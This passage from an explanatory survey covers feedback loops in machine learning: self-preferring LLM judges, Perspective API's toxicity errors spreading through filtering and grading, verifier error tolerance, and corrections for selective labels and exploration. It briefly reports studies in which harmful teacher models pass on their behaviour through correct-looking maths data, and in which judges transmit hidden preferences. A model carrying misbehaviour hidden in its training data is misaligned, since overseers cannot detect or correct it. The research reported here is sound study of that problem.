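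A later test found no such effect. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) trained two small models as dental-hygiene coaches on text written by Claude, and tested whether a Claude judge became more generous to them relative to a GPT judge as the amount of Claude text grew. No measure changed in the predicted direction for both models. The study is preliminary, covers one narrow task, and trained both models on the same data. It also can't rule out a bias that was already present with the smallest training set.

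Most recent work instead tests whether judges favour answers by their own model family. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) finds that they usually do, based on comparisons with human labels and with six unrelated judges. *Re-Search* (2026) measures a preference of 0.17 to 0.33 points, which is small next to the 1.2 points by which one of its judges overrates every model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference vanishes once the researchers control for other differences. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) suggests that judges favour text to which they assign high probability, since adjusting for that probability shrinks the measured preference by 61%. A student model trained on a judge's writing would presumably produce such text too.

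In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found that a judge's choices can pass on a hidden preference even when the candidate answers are only numbers. However, in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) measured small effects and detected none with judges from another model family.

### One classifier at both ends

Leakage inflates a grade because the teacher model and the judge model are related. Research on toxic language went further, often using the same tool to filter training data and to evaluate models. Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has scored text for toxicity since 2017 and is due to close at the end of 2026. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 29 used it to filter training data for language models and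 61 used it to evaluate such models.

Jigsaw's own early tests showed that the tool rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Other researchers found that it flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 but its English equivalent 0.97.

Hartmann and colleagues describe how Perspective's errors could spread to other models. When a developer removes everything that Perspective flags from the training data, the model is trained on less of the harmless writing by groups whose speech the tool misjudges. Other developers use its scores as labels to train new toxicity classifiers or to steer a model's output. Researchers then grade the results with Perspective or on benchmarks labelled with it.

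Suppose the tool wrongly flags 300 of 1,000 harmless comments in some dialect. If the tool's labels are used for grading, a new classifier that copies all 300 mistakes scores 100% on those comments, while one that correctly passes all 1,000 scores 70%. A developer who picks the higher score will deploy the classifier that copied the mistakes, and the carry-over factor for this error is 1. Only human labels, or a tool with different faults, would reveal the problem.

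Switching from Jigsaw's toxicity classifier to another may not help. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released, so it shares Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. Taori and Hashimoto used Detoxify to measure toxicity in their text experiment.

Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored one benchmark with a later version, the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models changed. A developer who compared an older model's original score with a newer model's score from the later version could have mistaken the change in Perspective for progress in the model.

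Nobody knows how much harm the full loop did. Hartmann and colleagues say in their position paper that their account of the loop rests on qualitative evidence. Researchers have measured the individual errors, but nobody has trained matching models with and without Perspective's filtering and followed a bias from the corpus to the final grade. To keep such work possible, Hartmann and colleagues have released the tool's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text.

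### How good a verifier must be

A filter can improve a successor model when it adds information that the predecessor lacked. If a model writes 100 programs and a developer keeps those that pass a set of tests, the tests add information about what the programs do that does not come from the model. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) lists compilers, unit tests and a geometry engine that checks solutions among the natural verifiers of this kind.

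They also calculate how many mistakes a verifier can make. Suppose a share p of the model's answers are wrong, and the verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. After filtering, right answers outnumber wrong ones if

(1 − p)·φ > p·ψ, which means p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The right-hand side is the breakdown point. For a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that a successor trained on the filtered answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below this point and always wrong if p is above it.

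| Verifier | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Fair | 80% | 40% | 67% |
| Good | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Strict | 8% | 2% | 80% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Only the ratio matters, so the strict verifier is no better than the good one, and it discards far more data. The formula also gives only an average, so a verifier with a good overall ratio may still keep mostly wrong answers about one group. The successor can then learn those mistakes as a pattern.

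Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small model that estimated the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values only 20% of the time. The model could often produce a good answer but could not pick it out. When it generated 50 candidates, at least one was that close 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was that close only 19% of the time.

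Training a successor on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times as many examples as the first model had, produced a worse model. Filtering the answers with a perfect verifier nearly doubled accuracy. Verifiers that let some wrong answers through also helped, provided their breakdown point was above about 65%, equivalent to keeping all the right answers and just over half of the wrong ones. The researchers consider this close to what their theory predicts. But the first model was wrong 80% of the time at that tolerance, so the formula would put the threshold nearer 80%. The formula seems to rank verifiers well without giving the exact threshold, perhaps because the successor still learns something from a slightly wrong eigenvalue.

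More capable models don't always make better verifiers. In a second experiment, Llama 2 summarised news articles, and several methods were used to select which summaries to keep for training. Selection by Llama 3, which wrote better summaries than Llama 2, worked about as well as choosing at random. Llama 2's own selection worked better, possibly because it favoured examples that were easy to learn. The best method compared each summary with one by a professional writer, which brought in human knowledge that the model lacked.

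Over many rounds of filtering and retraining, the predecessor's error fades and the verifier's error replaces it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, study linear regression with a verifier that accepts or rejects examples based on its own estimate of the coefficients, which may be wrong. They prove that retraining converges on the verifier's estimate as long as the amount of accepted data keeps growing. Each round multiplies the distance between the model and the verifier by at most ρ, a factor below 1.

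Suppose a model underestimates some quantity by 5 points, the verifier overestimates it by 2, and ρ is 0.7. The model's error then goes from −5 to −2.9, −1.4, −0.4, +0.3 and +0.8, and gradually approaches +2. A developer would see the model improve for four rounds and then slowly get worse. If the model had started with an error of only 1 point, verification would eventually have made it worse.

Yi and colleagues found a similar levelling-off with a model that draws handwritten digits. It began with 500 real images and was retrained 40 times on the 10% of its drawings that a verifier rated most realistic. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on 60,000 real images. The verifier had learned from those same 60,000 images, so the gain shows how much outside knowledge a filter can pass on to a model. Verifiers trained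 on fewer real images brought smaller gains or made the drawings worse.

Tests of correctness leave other properties unchecked. The harmful teachers in the previous section passed on their behaviour through mathematics solutions that were all correct. Even a perfect verifier can also change the mix of problems in the data. Suppose a model attempts equal numbers of easy and hard problems and solves 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Nine in ten of the surviving solutions are then for easy problems, so a successor is trained on few hard ones. Yi and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the best 10% of drawings for each digit separately, because the digits that were easiest to draw would otherwise have filled the training set.

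## Random decisions and untouched samples as a check on the loop

Developers need information from outside the loop to find out whether it is distorting their model because, as with refused applicants, the same records can be consistent with very different hidden outcomes. *Hidden Tails* gives a small example. Outcomes are known for 25% of cases, half of them 0 and half 1, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the cases. One model always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the known cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first model is wrong in 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the figures swap. More records of the same kind wouldn't show which model is better.

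The same problem arises when a prediction changes the outcome. Medical researchers have long studied a related problem called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive test.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

Suppose a recommender shows each of 1,000 visitors one of two items. It picks item A with probability 0.9 and item B with probability 0.1, and logs these probabilities. A gets 900 showings and 90 clicks, while B gets 100 showings and 20 clicks. The raw counts favour A by 90 to 20. Now divide each item's clicks by its chance of being on the screen:

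A: 90 / 0.9 = 100

B: 20 / 0.1 = 200

These figures estimate how many clicks each item would have got from all 1,000 visitors, and they favour B by 200 to 100. This is inverse-probability weighting. If a visitor sees an item with probability p and would click on it with probability c, the average weighted click is

p · c · (1/p) = c,

so the recommender's choice cancels out.

Clicks per showing would give the same answer here, 10% against 20%. The two methods differ when the recommender chooses who sees a film. Suppose a film appeals to 40% of 500 fans of its genre and 10% of 500 other people, or 25% overall. The recommender shows it to 400 of the fans, who click 160 times, and to 50 of the others, who click 5 times. Clicks per showing come to 37%. Weighting gives 160/0.8 + 5/0.1 = 250 clicks per 1,000 people, the correct 25%.

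The weights become a problem when the probabilities are small, because a few clicks then represent many people. For N visitors, the standard error of the weighted count is √(N·(c/p − c²)), where c is the share of visitors the item appeals to and p is the probability of showing it to a visitor. With 1,000 visitors and an item that appeals to 20% of them, the true count is 200.

| Chance of showing the item | Expected clicks | Each click counts as | Standard error of the estimate |
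|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 2 | 19 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 44 |
| 1% | 2 | 100 | 141 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | no estimate |

With a 1% chance, the item gets no clicks about one time in seven, and its estimated appeal is then zero. Developers often cap the weights to limit such swings, but a cap also brings back part of the predecessor's preference. In the first example, a cap of 5 would cut B's count from 200 to 100, the same as A's.

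A better option is to combine the weights with a model's predictions, as *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) does to evaluate models under selective labels. Suppose the predecessor predicted that 15% of visitors would click on B, or 150 in all. That implies 15 clicks from the 100 showings, but there were 20. Each of the 5 extra clicks counts ten times, which raises the estimate by 50 to 200. As long as the logged probabilities are right, the estimate is right on average, however wrong the predecessor was. A developer can therefore use old predictions to reduce noise without their errors biasing the estimate.

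None of this works when the probability is zero, as it is below a lender's strict cutoff or in a neighbourhood that police never visit. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that standard corrections often fail under selective labels, even if the records contain everything the decision-makers saw. Their own method uses agreement between experts. If several experts consistently reject a certain kind of case, it gives that case a negative label, as Chen, Li and Mao (2023) explain in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*. This is reasonable if experts who agree are usually right, but any prejudice they share enters the labels.

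### Exploration and its price

The direct remedy for a zero probability is exploration: making some decisions the model would not make, to learn their outcomes. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that without exploration a fixed cutoff can lock in a poor policy. If a lender starts out too strict and each new model refuses everyone its predecessor refused, the lender never reaches the best policy, even if that policy is a simple cutoff. Some learning methods change a model only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If the model already fits the accepted borrowers perfectly, these methods leave it unchanged, because a refused applicant can't appear in the data as a mistake.

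One simulation illustrates the problem with a bank that needs 70% of its borrowers to repay. The bank sets an initial cutoff on FICO scores, collects repayment records and fits a logistic regression to them. With an initial cutoff of 650 or more, the resulting policy was essentially useless, however many loans the bank made. Lower cutoffs led to nearly the best possible decisions, but they don't guarantee this, because with any strictly applied cutoff the bank never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid.

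An exploring lender gives every kind of applicant some chance of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that weighted records from such a lender are enough to learn a policy as close as desired to the best one. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds the same condition sufficient in a simpler problem where applicants have no recorded features. The lender need not choose strictly at random, since accepting every nth applicant would also work.

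Deciding every case by coin flip would also satisfy the condition, but nobody would release defendants that way. As a compromise, Kilbertus and colleagues suggest accepting everyone who scores above the model's cutoff and giving the rest a chance that shrinks as their scores fall. In lending, applicants who look creditworthy would still get their loans, and most of the loans granted by chance would go to applicants just below the cutoff, where a mistake costs least and new evidence is most likely to change a decision.

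They tested the idea on criminal records from Broward County, Florida, with a simulated authority that decided whom to release and retrained 200 times. The fixed cutoff did slightly better at first. After about 100 rounds, the exploring policies had higher total gains, even after subtracting what they had lost by exploring, and their release rates differed less between white people and others. A website that retrains every night would reach 100 rounds in a little over three months, but a lender that retrains once a year would need a century. The simulation also drew from the same fixed set of people throughout, so what the policies learned from early exploration never went out of date.

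Approving refused loan applicants at random can cost a lender money because some of the loans go bad. In the earlier example, a lender refused the 1,000 applicants a year in group A because its model predicted that 70% would repay, below the break-even rate of 75%. With the same profits and losses per loan, each trial loan loses $20 on average if the model is right. The lender needs about 256 loans to distinguish a true rate of 80% from the break-even rate with a margin of two standard errors, and those loans would lose about $5,000 in total if the model is right. If the true rate is 80%, the trial makes money and the lender can start lending to the whole group. Approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants, as Scarone and Baeza-Yates did, would yield only 20 to 50 loans a year in this group, too few to distinguish the two rates with that margin.

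The same trial in a group where only 40% repay would cost nearly $36,000 and almost certainly change nothing. The lender's accounts also leave out the harm to borrowers who default and damage their credit records. A recommender loses far less by exploring. Showing an item that 5% of people click instead of one that 10% click loses about 5 clicks per 100 showings.

### Noise added to a live predictor

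Exploration changes decisions, but Wager, Chamandy and colleagues at Stanford and Google found a way to detect feedback by changing predictions only slightly (*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, 2013). They imagine a search engine that predicts which results are "newsy" and features them. Featured results get more clicks, and more clicks raise the next newsiness prediction. Today's and tomorrow's predictions would be strongly correlated even without this loop, so the correlation alone doesn't show that there is feedback.

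Their method adds a small random number ν to each prediction before the system uses it. Because ν is unrelated to anything else in the world, it can be related to the next prediction only through feedback. If the effect is linear, its size is

β = Cov(next prediction, ν) / Var(ν).

When β is 0.2, a fifth of any change made to today's prediction reappears in tomorrow's. Engineers can use the method without switching the predictor off. They also don't need to know the path the feedback takes, which is useful in a large system where many classifiers feed one another.

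The noise can be small if there are many cases. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.1 on the log-odds scale, enough to move a 50% prediction to 52.5%. If the next predictions vary by 0.5 for other reasons, then 100,000 cases give β a standard error of

0.5 / (0.1 · √100,000) ≈ 0.016,

so a β of 0.05 would stand out.

To test their method, Wager and colleagues took about 100,000 historical cases from a classifier in use at a search engine and altered the data with half a dozen rules that imitated feedback. The method recovered the shape of the effect, though not perfectly. It also worked well in six further simulations, including one with no feedback. These tests show that the method can detect a loop of a realistic size, but they don't measure how much feedback the live search engine had.

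β resembles the carry-over factor, with one important difference. Wager and colleagues kept the model fixed and looked for changes in its inputs. If a developer retrains the model, independent noise on each case largely averages out, just as random labelling errors do. Measuring what a successor inherits would probably require shifting the predictions for whole groups of similar cases.

### Patients whom the score never reaches

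Noise leaves everyone exposed to the predictor, but the developers of a clinical score need to know patients' risk when no score is in use. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes setting aside a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors give them the usual care, and the developers train the next model on their records alone. Patients who had a score but no treatment can't replace this group, because the score helped to determine who went untreated. In Scotland, such a group would have shown how often patients had emergency admissions without version 3 of SPARRA.

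The holdout group must be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the score. For N patients, of whom n are held out, the total harm is

k₁·n + k₂(n)·(N − n).

Here k₁ is the average harm to a patient without a score, and k₂(n) is the average harm to a patient whose score came from a model trained on n people. If k₂(n) falls towards a floor k* in proportion to 1/n, so that k₂(n) = k* + a/n, the total is lowest at

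n = √(a·N / (k₁ − k*)).

A population four times as large therefore needs only twice as many held-out patients.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. They imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that developers update every five years, or every 400,000 pregnancies. They estimate that the best holdout size is 10,271, or 2.6% of those pregnancies. A second method gives 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 against 8,172), so the exact size matters little. They advise erring on the large side, because too small a group leads to a poor score for everyone else. The original patient data weren't available, so they used synthetic data that resembled them.

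One objection to a holdout group is that doctors would knowingly leave some women without a useful warning. The paper's figures imply about 17 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the held-out women over five years, or about 32 with its other estimate of how often pre-eclampsia occurs without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. They prove that if risks drift over time and a score helps in proportion to its accuracy, the avoidable harm from never updating the score, or from updating it on affected records, grows at least in proportion to the population, N. With a well-sized holdout group and sufficiently frequent updates, this harm grows only in proportion to N^(2/3).

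That reply concerns the total number of cases, but the objection is partly about who bears them. The held-out women take the risk, and women who become pregnant after the update benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that doctors must use a less accurate score where it is intolerable for even one person to go without one. Holdout groups are easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care is often adequate and a missed case does little harm.

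A holdout group can also become contaminated, because doctors who have used a score for years may learn which patients it flags and treat held-out patients accordingly. Assigning separate doctors to the two groups would reduce this. So far only proofs and simulations support the method, and the paper reports no hospital trial.

### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Random assignment sometimes creates a natural experiment. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random, each judge sees a similar mix of people, but some judges release more of them. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom miss their hearing, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, 12 of whom miss theirs.

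*The Selective Labels Problem* uses such differences to compare a model with a judge. The method, called contraction, starts with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and removes the 20 whom the model rates riskiest. The outcomes of the other 70 are all known. If 8 of them missed their hearing, compared with 12 for the strict judge at the same release rate, the model did better. The comparison is valid even if the judges noticed things that weren't in the records. It assumes that the model would also have jailed the 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed, and it can't test any policy more lenient than the most lenient judge. The paper reports experiments on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

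Chen and colleagues go further and use the assignment of judges to estimate the risk for everyone, including people no judge released. With two judges, their formula becomes

(18% − 12%) / (90% − 70%) = 30%.

But this answer is impossible here. The lenient judge's records lack only 10 outcomes, so the true rate must be between 18% and 28%. The formula has estimated the risk among defendants on whom the judges disagree, who are riskier than average. It gives the right rate for all defendants only if the unrecorded facts that divide the judges are unrelated to risk. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many settings, and they also derive the range of answers possible without it. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise gives ranges when a judge saw more than the records contain. It gives exact answers only if labels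 are missing at random and every kind of case has some chance of being observed.

An automated predecessor provides less variation in decisions to learn from, because one scorecard with one cutoff applies the same rule to every applicant. A lender could, for instance, compare applicants from before and after a change of cutoff, provided that the economy and the mix of applicants stayed the same.

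### What a lender can certify

Without any such differences, a lender can still state how far it is willing to suppose that refused applicants differ from accepted ones, and work out what follows. *Hidden Tails* expresses this as a number Γ, which limits the ratio between the odds of an outcome among hidden cases and the odds among observed cases with the same features. If the observed default rate is p, the hidden rate must lie between

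p / (p + Γ(1 − p)) and Γp / (1 − p + Γp).

Consider again the 400 similar applicants of whom a lender accepted 100, with 10 defaults.

| Γ | Possible default rate among the 300 refused | Among all 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5.3% to 18.2% | 6.4% to 16.1% |
| 3 | 3.6% to 25.0% | 5.2% to 21.3% |

The true overall rate of 17.5% assumed earlier lies within the range for Γ = 3 but outside the range for Γ = 2. The lender's own records can't show which Γ is right, so the choice has to be based on other knowledge, and the certificate's reliability depends on that choice.

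More data of the same kind don't remove this uncertainty. The paper studies a model's average loss in its worst cases. In simulations, the certified range for this loss narrowed from a width of 0.61 to 0.15 as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000, and it would still be about 0.09 wide with unlimited data.

Ignoring the hidden cases can reverse a choice between models. Among three models tested on LendingClub's 2012 records, the one with the lowest error in the worst 5% of issued loans had the highest estimated error in the worst 5% of all applications, based on the extended repayment model described earlier. A firmer test used only issued loans and hid about 55% of their known outcomes, in 20 different ways. With Γ set correctly at 3, the method ranked 37 of 60 pairs of models correctly for the worst 5% of cases and left the other 23 unranked. Assuming that hidden and observed loans did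 not differ produced a ranking every time, but 16 of 120 comparisons were wrong across two definitions of the worst cases.

The same calculation identifies which missing labels would reduce the ambiguity most if recovered. In that test, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity when the method chose the cases, and 16% when they were chosen at random. This works for outcomes that were recorded elsewhere or can still be found, such as a patient's readmission to another hospital, but not for refused applicants, who have no outcome to recover.

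Such ranges can guide training as well as testing. Valdrighi and colleagues train models against the worst case in each range and show how records of people accepted in earlier rounds can narrow the ranges. In their lending simulation, the resulting models performed nearly as well as models trained with every label.

### Untouched samples for language models

For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a holdout group is text that people wrote before generative models became common. In the small-model experiments described earlier, mixing some of this text into every generation limited the damage. It is also useful for testing. Shumailov and colleagues could see their later models deteriorate because they tested each one on real articles, and a test on the previous model's output might have missed the decline. But old text contains nothing about recent events and has its own biases. To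 get more text known to be written by people, a developer would have to commission it under conditions that rule out chatbots.

Records of origin serve a similar purpose to a recommender's logged probabilities. A useful record includes the model that wrote a text, the prompt, and the alternatives that a user or filter discarded. If sunsets make up half of an image generator's pictures but 55% of the ones people keep, a developer who has stored the rejected pictures can measure the shift and correct for it by reweighting the kept pictures. There is little evidence that such records help. Google DeepMind's team traced two of Gemini's faults to particular training answers because it knew which model had written each answer and could swap them, but that was a single informal study. Web pages seldom come with such records, and annotators who secretly use chatbots can make the records false.

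The best-supported check is to collect fresh labels from people who haven't seen the model's answer and, ideally, have never worked with the model. Schroeder and colleagues needed such labels to find out how much of GPT-4's apparent score was due to its own suggestions.

A developer needs blind labels for only some cases, provided it chooses them at random and weights them. In the earlier example, the model mislabelled 200 of 1,000 comments, including 80 of the 700 that no moderator reviewed. If people label a random 70 of those 700 without seeing the model's verdict, they will find about 8 mistakes. Each represents 10 mistakes among the 700, which gives the correct estimate of 80, with a margin of about 50 either way. Labelling 280 comments instead would cut the margin to about 20.
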